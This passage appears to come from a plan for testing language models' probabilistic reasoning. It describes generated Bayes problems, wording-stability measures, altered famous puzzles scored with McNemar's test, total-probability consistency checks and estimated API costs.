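A program generates the numerical problems. In one problem, 30% of pumps are faulty, and a warning light comes on for 70% of the faulty pumps and 20% of the working ones. The model must give the probability that a pump is faulty if its light is on, which is 0.21/0.35, or 60%. The model answers each problem six times, with different wordings and repeated runs of the same wording. Researchers measure accuracy by averaging the error over the six answers. They measure stability by comparing the typical difference between answers to two wordings with the difference between two runs of one wording.

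The 30 altered problems should come from 30 different famous ones, because variants of a single puzzle would not be independent. This part of the test can detect only a large effect. If the model fails nine altered problems whose controls it solves, and solves one whose control it fails, the exact version of McNemar's test gives a probability of about 2% that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. For a split of eight to two, the probability is 11%.

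Strong models will probably solve nearly all the problems that use numbers, so the third part replaces the numbers with phrases such as "usually" and "rarely". In separate conversations, the model gives four probabilities: that there is a fault, that the light is on, that there is a fault if the light is on, and that there is a fault if the light is off. By the law of total probability, the last three answers imply a value for the first. If the model answers 30%, 35%, 70% and 14%, the implied value is 0.35 × 0.70 + 0.65 × 0.14 = 33.6%, and the contradiction is 3.6 points. The arbitrage score described earlier is another way to measure the contradiction's size. Averaging the two runs reduces randomness, and the formulas in the section on wording noise then separate scatter between wordings from lasting contradiction. With 50 items, the team could detect a large lasting contradiction but could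 not rank models with similar results.

Potash paid about $4 for 1,590 calls to GPT-6.1 Sol and $18 for the same number to Claude Opus 5.5. At those prices, and with answers of similar length, the 1,860 calls in this test would cost about $5 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $21 for Claude Opus 5.5. Repeating the test with reasoning off, where the model allows that, would double the calls to 3,720 and show how much the result depends on reasoning.
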